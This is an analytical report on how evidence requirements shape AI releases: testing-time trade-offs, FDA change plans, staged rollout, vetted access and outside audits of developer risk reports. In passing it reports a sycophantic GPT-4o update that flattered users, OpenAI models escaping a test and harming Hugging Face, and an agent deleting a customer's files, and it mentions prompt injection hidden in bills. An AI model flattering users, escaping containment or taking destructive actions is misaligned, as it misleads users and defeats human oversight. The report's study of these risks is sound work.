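Strict gates can make a team faster overall, but only if the gates are quick or the team would often release bad candidates without them. Supporters sometimes argue that strict gates save time because undoing a bad release takes longer than preventing one.

Suppose one candidate in ten is bad, the gate catches 80% of those, and dealing with a fault takes the team 20 days longer if it is found after release. The gate then saves an average of 1.6 days per candidate. The team saves time overall if the gate adds half a day, but if it adds five days, the team loses time unless more than about 31% of its candidates are bad.

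The 20 days can include only the extra work caused by finding the fault late, such as restoring the old version, investigating complaints and interrupting other projects. Engineers have to fix the fault itself either way. OpenAI completed its GPT-4o rollback about four days after the full rollout, but the investigation and new tests took further staff time.

As human review declined at the company He and colleagues studied, the proportion of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-written change. This is partial evidence that human review had not been preventing many rollbacks, but automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught what people missed. He and colleagues also warn that these measures leave out incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, so problems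 may appear later.

The claim that evidence requirements save time overall is most convincing for automated checks that run in minutes on every change, because they catch faults while the author still remembers the work. A gate that lasts weeks will rarely save that much time later. It has to be justified by the harm it prevents to users and the public, which none of these calculations includes.

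### How much time frontier models get

No study has isolated how much evidence requirements slow the release of frontier models. Only a few companies build such models, and they tend to change their requirements, methods and staffing at the same time as the models. A longer gap between two releases might come from stricter requirements, a harder training run or a shortage of chips.

The best-known figures come from the Financial Times, which reported on 11 April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

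The complaints were also about the quality of the tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Testers had also worked on checkpoints that OpenAI later developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

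OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the report, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up and would still use experts for deeper checks.

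The reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and grade. With enough chips, 30,000 test conversations take hours, so a drop from months to days needn't mean less evidence of that kind. But people have to try things to discover an ability that nobody has written a test for. According to Windows Central, the Financial Times also reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

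Suppose a team takes 60 days on average to discover a hidden ability and is equally likely to succeed on any day. It would have a 95% chance of finding the ability within six months, but only an 11% chance within a week. To reach 95% in a week, it would have to search about 26 times as fast. More testers and better tools would help, but OpenAI's testing had probably not sped up that much by 2025.

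Developers could supply much of the missing data by publishing the date training finished, the date of each gate decision, and how long any rework took. Outsiders could then compare updates that only just triggered a full assessment with similar ones that only just avoided it. The difference in lead time would be a fair estimate of how much time the assessment added.

### Competition over testing time

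The people who spoke to the Financial Times attributed the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. A developer that shortens its testing benefits from releasing first, while the public bears much of the added risk.

Two developers can end up doing less testing than either wants. Suppose each would earn $50 million from a new model if they launched together, and launching first moves $20 million from the slower developer to the faster one. Cutting tests costs a developer an average of $10 million in lawsuits and repairs.

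| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | $50 million | $30 million |
| Developer cuts testing | $60 million | $40 million |

Each developer earns $10 million more by cutting its tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut them, and neither launches first. Each earns $40 million instead of the $50 million it would have earned if both had kept their tests.

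The result depends on how much a head start is worth. If launching first were worth only $5 million, full testing would be the better choice in both cases. Developers can also hold back even when the incentives favor speed, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026. But a company that relies on restraint has to make that choice again for every release.

A rule that applies to all developers can remove the advantage of cutting tests. If both developers in the example must test fully, neither gets ahead of the other, and each earns $50 million. Both still lose some time compared with having no requirement.

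annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule of this kind for the stage before a company's own staff use a model. A legislature would set a minimum period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ended. The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. In an emergency, such as an attack by another AI model that only the new one could counter, the auditor could release a named checkpoint early.

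The developer could keep training the same model during the wait. annawang decided against also blocking the next checkpoint, partly because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The fixed overhead of a release creates the same problem, since a team will make fewer submissions as the overhead of each one grows.

A minimum period is easy to enforce, because an auditor only has to compare dates and fingerprints. But like the wait that Amodei recommends, it doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time well, and a developer that gathered all the evidence it needed in four days would still have to wait another six. A common standard for the evidence would deal with both problems, but regulators would have to agree on the tests and keep them up to date.

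The rule also has to cover the main competitors. If a third developer in another country can release after three days, the two that test fully may still lose customers to it, and they will press their government to shorten the testing period.

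## Lighter requirements for small changes and small audiences

If every update has to pass the same tests, a team that edits one sentence of an assistant's instructions must gather as much evidence as a team that trains a new model. A developer can reduce this work by requiring less evidence for small changes, or by letting a small group use a candidate before it has the evidence required for a full release. It can still keep strict requirements for risky releases.

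### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The maker of an AI medical device normally needs a new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in 2022 lets the FDA authorise planned changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains how.

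One of the agency's invented examples is software that watches intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it later to reduce false alarms, and goes through these steps:

1. It describes the change. False alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the software detects) stays within a set margin of the original's.
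2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and updating. The protocol fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each planned change, how the changes affect one another, and what all of them would do together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. When the maker has retrained the software, it tests the new version against both the original and the most recent version.
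6. If the new version passes, the maker records the change, releases it and tells users what is different. If it fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

The exemption covers only what is in the plan. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new authorisation to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different method of establishing the right answers, so it also needs a new authorisation. If a maker departs from its plan and sells the device anyway, the FDA can seek an injunction or seize the product.

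A maker that retrains its software four times could replace four reviews, each with a target of about 90 days, with one review of a plan covering all four changes. But it has to know years ahead what it will want to change, and the FDA recommends including only a few specific changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The share may be low partly because the final guidance didn't come out until December of that year.

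Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already been updated under a plan. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 37 of the 83 who had the disease, and the old one detected 34. The results were consistent with anything from a 1.2-point fall in sensitivity to a 9.1-point rise. The plan allowed a fall of up to 10 percentage points, so the new version passed.

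Testing both versions on the same patients makes a comparison more precise, which helps when the sample is small. The two versions disagreed on only about 10 of the 300 patients, so chance was unlikely to create a large false difference. The 10-point margin is generous, however, because the old version found 41% of cases and a version 10 points worse would find almost a quarter fewer. The plan also required the new version to meet the original's minimum standards, though, of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker.

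### Which changes count as large

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, according to *Update Opacity* (2026). *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes the American and European approaches as largely alike in this respect. However, the FDA reviews the plan for changes to a medical device in the United States, while most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU do their own assessments. A company that sells CV-screening software could write a very broad plan and approve it itself.

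The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. *Update Opacity* lists new data sources, relabelled data and even new safety controls among the changes that can matter for compliance. If the CV-screening company retrains its software on this year's hires, the software may become less accurate for older applicants even if none of its code changes.

Customers can also trigger the rule. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. An employer that retrains the software on its own staff records might have to do the conformity assessment itself. This prevents the original provider's evidence from covering a product that the provider no longer controls, but it may also discourage customers from fixing faults.

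*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* also points out that test results for one trained model do not apply to the next one, even if the company trains both with the same method. Approving a plan approves only the method, so each resulting model still needs its own test.

AI developers mostly use capability to decide when a release needs more evidence. Anthropic, for example, does extra analysis of any public model that is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. This approach can miss changes in behaviour. The problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which combined several changes, was flattery rather than dangerous new abilities.

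Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including those analysed only in a system card. The baseline can therefore rise with each release, so a long series of modest improvements might never trigger an extra analysis. The company's regular Risk Report is the safeguard in that case.

If the baseline is fixed instead, small steps eventually add up to a clear difference and trigger the requirement. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. But once the company's models are well past that baseline, each new frontier model needs a report, however small the latest step.

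### How exempt changes add up

Suppose a company exempts from full testing any update that lowers accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. If ten updates each lower it by half a point, none triggers a full test, and the product ends up 5 points less accurate. If the company also compared each update with the original, as the FDA recommends, the second update would trigger a full test because the total loss would reach 1 point. The FDA also prevents the loss from spreading to other products by requiring a maker that wants to show its device is equivalent to an existing one to compare it with the version the agency authorised, not a version since changed under a plan.

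Comparison with the original works only for qualities the company measures. If each exempt change has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the short test can't detect, the product has a 33% chance of containing at least one such fault after 40 independent changes. Changes can also combine to cause a fault that none of them would cause alone.

A company can limit both problems by running the full test after a fixed number of exempt changes. If a full test costs $80,000 and a short one $2,000, running the full test on all 40 changes costs $3.2 million. Running it on every tenth change and the short one on the rest costs $392,000, about an eighth as much. A fault can then remain for up to nine more changes before the company has a good chance of finding it, and engineers will have more changes to search through for the cause.

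A product can also change without its maker doing anything, because many companies build on a model that another developer may update at any time. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering options for handling such updates, from a note in the maker's own records to authorisation before the update takes effect. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that generative AI may get worse without any distinct change, while current quality rules require new checks only after a design change. Repeating a fixed set of tests on a schedule would catch some of this. A maker can also ask its supplier for a version that stays the same until the maker has tested the next one.

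Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose a broader list of triggers for AI agents, including changes in tools, data, cost, scale and authority. Each trigger reopens only the tests it affects. In their fictional example, a bank lets its assistant read bills from a new source. The bank must retest for malicious instructions hidden in bills and for leaks of private data, but it can reuse its evidence on payments because customers still approve each one the same way. The bank can restrict the assistant at once if something looks wrong, but needs a new decision to give it more freedom. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework leads to better decisions.

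### Starting with a few patients

A requirement can also tie the amount of checking to the number of people exposed. Suppose a state approves a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

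In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so the pilot produces evidence at little risk. In the second, a mistake reaches the patient, but the physician should find it soon afterwards. In the third, the physician will miss most mistakes unless a patient complains.

If an AI writes 100 prescriptions without a serious error, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3%. With 500 error-free prescriptions, that limit falls to 0.6%. But a dangerous reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 500. The state can limit the possible harm mainly by restricting what the AI may prescribe, for example to a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The same patient numbers would be much too low for a system that prescribes opioids.

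The value of the weekly sample depends on its size. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 50. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the physician has a 92% chance of seeing at least one error within a week. If it rises to 1%, the chance is 39%, and ten patients a week will receive a bad prescription in the meantime. Physicians may also check less carefully after hundreds of correct prescriptions, as human code reviewers seem to have done when their workload grew.

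### Gradual rollout and automatic rollback

Software companies often release an update to 1% of users, then 5%, 25% and finally everyone, and stop if something goes wrong. With automatic rollback, a program monitors measures such as crashes or complaints and restores the old version when one crosses a limit.

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day and an update causes a serious failure in 1 conversation in 10,000. The company needs to see 20 failures before it is sure there is a problem.

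| Audience | Time to see 20 failures | Time to restore the old version | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | About 30 minutes | 1 day | 1,020 |
| 1% of users | 2 days | 1 day | 30 |
| Everyone, with automatic rollback | About 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 27 |

The company has to see 20 failures in every case. The small audience helps by limiting the failures that happen while people decide what to do and restore the old version. Automatic rollback limits them nearly as well, and the company finds the problem two days sooner.

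But a rollback program can respond only to failures it can count. Users gave the sycophantic GPT-4o update good ratings, so a program based on ratings would have left it running. Slow harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, may take weeks to appear in any measure, and by then the update has usually reached everyone. Restoring the old version also protects only other customers and doesn't reverse what the new version already did, such as when an agent has deleted a customer's files.

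Automatic rollback can also cause false holds. If the program checks once an hour, and each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a sound update has an 82% chance of at least one unnecessary rollback in its first week. The company can avoid most of these by using a statistical limit that stays valid however often the program checks. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. This is worth settling before release because an old version may not be able to read data that the new one has saved.

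### Early access for vetted users

A developer can also choose its first users for their trustworthiness. In October 2024, Anthropic described a planned tiered-access system for partners whose work, such as safety testing, requires looser safeguards. Anthropic would vet each partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its intended use, which would partly make up for the weaker protection.

Vetted access is most useful when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. If a model is good at finding security flaws, companies that maintain important software can use it to find and fix their own before criminals can use it. For example, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, giving a short list of partners access first.

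Security engineers in a small, vetted group who use a model every day will find many of its ordinary faults, but their use won't show how often the public would misuse it. If 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, a random group of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and vetting lowers that chance further. The company should therefore expect a month without misuse even if its safeguards are poor. Cuneo and colleagues argue more generally that an absence of incidents is informative only if the organisation could have detected them.

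### The case for learning from release

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", in which it releases a series of increasingly capable models and learns from how people use and misuse each one. It argues that no laboratory can predict everything the public will do with a model, and that gradual releases give people and institutions time to adapt. There is good evidence for the first claim. For example, OpenAI's own simulations did not show the rise in emotional reliance with GPT-5.4, which only real use revealed.

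Karnofsky (2024) applies a similar idea to safety rules, arguing in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should adopt imperfect commitments early and revise them often, as they do with products. Mature risk management could take decades, and some questions may have no good answer until dangerous systems exist. He therefore thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour in early policies and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

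This argument supports releasing rules early, but it doesn't establish that companies should release models early. A company can replace a poor rule next month, but it may be unable to undo the harm a poor model did. Frequent revision also doesn't guarantee improvement. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and some of the most important changes made its requirements easier to meet. Karnofsky acknowledges that governments would find the approach harder, because each change to a law can start a new political fight. He suggests governments could, for example, require outside audits but leave the details to companies.

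The strongest objection to learning from release is that the people who bear the risk have often not agreed to it. A patient in a drug trial hears about the dangers and can refuse, but someone in a random 2% of users chosen by a company usually doesn't know about the test. Outsiders can be harmed too, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's models escaped from a test. Developers could reduce this problem by asking for volunteers, although volunteers may not resemble other users. At a minimum, developers could tell people what has changed, as the FDA recommends for medical devices.

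Learning from release is also reasonable only when the first harm is small, such as a rude answer or a wrong restaurant address, rather than something as serious as a successful attack on a hospital.

The FDA is considering a limited version of the trade. In an August discussion paper, it asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorising a generative AI device in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). FDA Law Blog lists possible forms of monitoring, including regular benchmarks and clinicians' review of a sample of outputs. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the discussion paper leaves open what evidence a maker needs for a change that an AI grader selected. Without a requirement for separate evidence, the maker could use the same grader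 to choose an update and to declare it safe.

### Choosing how to release

A release to a small audience can catch more defects than offline testing. Suppose a new version has a 10% chance of containing a defect that would cost $5 million at full release, and each week of delay costs $200,000. The company can release it to everyone now, test it offline for a week and catch 60% of defects, or release it to 2% of users for a week and catch 80%.

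| Option | Cost of delay | Expected cost of defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A week of offline tests | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| A week with 2% of users | $196,000 | $108,000 | $304,000 |

In the last row, the delay costs slightly less because 2% of users already have the update. The defects that the trial misses have an expected cost of $100,000, and those it catches add $8,000 for the harm they do to the small group before the company stops the trial.

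The best choice depends on the cost of delay and the size of the possible harm. Releasing now would be cheapest if a week's delay cost more than $400,000. Running the offline tests and then the trial would cost about $439,000 in total, so the second week isn't worth it here. The company should do both if the defect would cost more than about $15 million.

The calculation includes all the harm, whoever suffers it. If the company would pay only $1 million of the $5 million and users would bear the rest, the company's expected cost is $100,000 for releasing now and about $218,000 for the trial. It would save money by releasing immediately, even though the trial is much better overall. An evidence requirement from outside the company is most useful in cases like this.

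The ranking reverses when one user can cause all the harm. Suppose the defect lets anyone who finds it steal $5 million, and the 2% group includes someone who will. The theft then happens whether or not the company notices the defect, so the trial becomes the worst option, with an expected cost of $696,000, compared with $500,000 for releasing now and $400,000 for offline tests.

The more thieves there are among the users, the more likely the trial group is to include one. With one thief, a random 2% of users would include that person 2% of the time, and the trial would still be the cheapest option. With about 15, the chance rises to 26%, and offline tests cost the same as the trial. With 50, the chance is 64%, and the trial costs more than releasing to everyone immediately.

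Vetting the group lowers this chance, but honest users are also less likely to find a defect that only a thief would look for, so the trial would catch fewer than 80% of such defects. For this kind of harm, a company learns more by paying a red team to attempt the theft on a copy of the system that holds no real money.

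## What the record is worth to auditors

When a company releases a model, outsiders usually learn little more than the decision. To check whether that decision followed from the evidence, an auditor needs a record of what the company knew at the time.

### What an auditor needs

The record has to identify the exact version the company tested, including the model's weights, its standing instructions and any filters around it, because a change to any of these can change the answers. The auditor also needs the test inputs and the settings, such as how many answers the testers sampled for each prompt. The record should give the standard for passing, the date the company set it, and every result, including tests that crashed or that nobody graded. It should also name the person who approved the release and explain any exception they made and any objection they overruled.

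Software can save most of this record automatically, and Protom's AGO gate already keeps versioned evidence for its decisions. Objections and exceptions take more effort because someone has to write them down, so a busy team is more likely to leave them out.

The hypothetical self-harm requirement allows at most two bad answers in 2,000 stored conversations. Suppose the company set that limit and finalized the set of conversations on 1 April, and the candidate model finished training on 4 May. Clinicians graded 1,988 answers and found two bad ones. The other 12 are missing because the test system timed out. One clinician thought a third answer was bad, but two colleagues outvoted her. On 14 May the head of safety approved the limited release, with an exception that gave the clinicians another week to grade the missing answers.

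A full record contains all of this. A thin one might contain a single line: "Passed self-harm test, score above 99.8%. Approved by Safety."

| What the auditor wants to know | From the full record | From the thin record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company release the version it tested? | Yes, the digital fingerprints match | Unknown |
| Did it set the bar before it saw the results? | Yes, 33 days before training ended | Unknown |
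| How many answers were bad? | Two, with one in dispute and 12 ungraded | Between none and three |
| How close was the decision? | One more bad answer would have meant failure | Unknown |
| Who accepted the remaining risk? | The head of safety, on a condition | Someone in the safety team |

With the full record, the auditor can read the disputed answer and run the 12 missing conversations on the saved version. If one of those answers is bad, the candidate probably should have failed. A model can respond differently each time, so the new answers may differ from the ones the clinicians would have seen. The auditor should therefore run each conversation several times.

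Twelve missing results out of 2,000 could matter if the timeouts weren't random. Long conversations may be more likely to time out, and a person in distress may write at length. If the timeouts were random and the true failure rate were 0.1%, there would be only about a 1% chance of a bad answer among the twelve. An auditor with the thin record wouldn't know there was anything to check.

### Why the bar should come first

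An auditor can compare test results with a threshold the company set before testing. Without one, the auditor has to judge the company's later argument that the results were good enough, and wonder which other arguments the company would have accepted.

Suppose a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing any one reasonable analysis of its results. If the team tries ten analyses whose results are independent and reports the best, the chance of a pass rises to about 40%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real increase would be smaller, but the auditor can't estimate it without knowing how many analyses the team tried.

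A bar set in advance also has to be clear. Anthropic's policy page lists the dated versions of its policy, some with a marked-up copy showing what changed, so readers can see that Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of progress, which in the earlier wording could have meant how fast AI capabilities improve or how productive researchers are. Anthropic clarified that it means how fast capabilities improve.

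The two readings gave very different results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. The staff's answers would have been far past the threshold under the productivity reading, but the result was a close call under the reading Anthropic chose.

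Sometimes a company has a good reason to change its bar, such as finding that a test has a faulty grader. It should then record the change as an exception and keep the old bar alongside the new one, so an auditor can see whether the candidate would have failed without the change.

### Scoring a forecast

An auditor can check a numerical forecast against what happens after the release, the way OpenAI compared its deployment simulations with real use. If a company writes only that the risk of a rollback is "low", almost any outcome fits. But suppose it gives each of 20 releases a 5% chance of a rollback, and four are rolled back. If the forecasts were right and the releases independent, four or more rollbacks would occur only about 1.6% of the time, so the auditor can reasonably conclude that the company was too optimistic.

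The Brier score measures how good such forecasts were:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the company gave for release i, and oᵢ is 1 if a rollback happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The company in the example scores 0.1825, and a forecaster who had given 20% every time would have scored 0.16.

This works poorly for catastrophes. A year without one hardly distinguishes a company that put the chance at 1% from one that put it at 0.01%, because both forecasts made such a year very likely. Companies could forecast more common events that bear on the same risk, such as how often their monitors will catch a model exceeding its permissions.

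When a risk estimate is expressed in words, it's hard to tell how much it has changed. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That could mean the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

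### The missing survey answer

Anthropic has published outside reviews of its risk reports since October 2025, when it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) with one review by their colleagues and another by METR. The reviews give readers second opinions from people who did not write the report. METR had seen drafts with and without redactions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

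A later review shows what an auditor can find. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests were too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

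Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR called the summary inaccurate and expected the company to correct it.

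METR also found problems with the survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so all 16 could have chosen it while putting the chance at 45%. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could bias the results, although METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the threshold.

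METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. This is a serious criticism of the record, because some of the reassuring evidence came from months of public use and so was not available to Anthropic when it decided to release the model.

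### The disagreement over a factor of two

METR found a subtler problem in Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

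METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public version's "less than two", which would also have been true of 1.2. The difference matters because two is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The public version therefore understated how close the company was to that threshold, and only someone who had seen the private version could have known this.

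In a separate study, METR made its own estimate of the acceleration. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) summarized the result without much of this detail, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

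Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but not most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

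Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. Detailed evidence about how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and many of the people who want this evidence published also want AI development to slow down. But the redactions are a serious problem for readers, because the evidence was open to interpretation and they have to accept METR's reading of it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

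Unpublished evidence also makes it harder to judge the auditor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies can't as easily get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra works at METR, so she is asking for scrutiny of her own organisation. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and notes that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

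### Access and independence

METR reviewed different parts of Anthropic's work in 2026 on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from when they reviewed its misalignment section. Their write-up, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describes the review as relatively lightweight.

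| Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the published text | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal report alone | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Acceleration of research, October | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

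In these three cases, Anthropic redacted the most from the review for which it had given METR the deepest access, but deeper access doesn't have to mean more redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

An unused veto power still matters, because an auditor may soften a draft to avoid a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions. METR published both the original and updated text of its February review, so readers can see exactly what changed. In future, METR wants to limit companies to redactions.

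Lin and colleagues point out that the developer usually has the best data on how its system fails, but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. They would keep developers involved in evaluations, since outsiders often can't do a meaningful evaluation without them. To address the conflict of interest, they recommend openness about definitions and methods, controlled access to data, and independent replication where possible.

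Anthropic proposes giving auditors internal access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

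Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. This is better than leaving the choice to the executives whose decision is under review. But an auditor who needs the company's goodwill for future access still has a reason to be lenient, even if they own no shares and take no fee.

Wider access also creates more places from which secrets can leak, and an auditor that holds confidential material from several developers is an obvious target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive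 information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

A developer can also answer specific questions instead of handing over everything. Before the release of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A checklist is much quicker than an investigation inside the company, though it depends more on honest answers.

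### The White House deadlines

Outside audits will soon spread beyond the companies that volunteered early. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the White House set a deadline of 31 December for each company to hire an outside auditor (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company also has to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models.

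*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will settle standards for their controls and hold board reviews in January. They therefore have to choose their auditors before the standards are due. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it carries no penalties for missing a deadline.

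It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but that is poor evidence that anyone has checked a release properly. An auditor who sees only summaries, or who reports three months after a release, can meet the deadline without affecting the decision. Cotra objects to the general enthusiasm for auditing because she thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outside groups should concentrate on producing new evidence. She is right about claims such as "low risk", but claims about whether a company tested the right version or applied its own bar are precise enough to audit now.

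### What compliance records leave out

An accurate record may still be the wrong evidence for a claim about safety. Like the driverless-car reports that Lin and colleagues criticise, records kept for compliance can't automatically support comparisons between systems. A system with more users has more chances to fail, and companies differ in what they notice and count.

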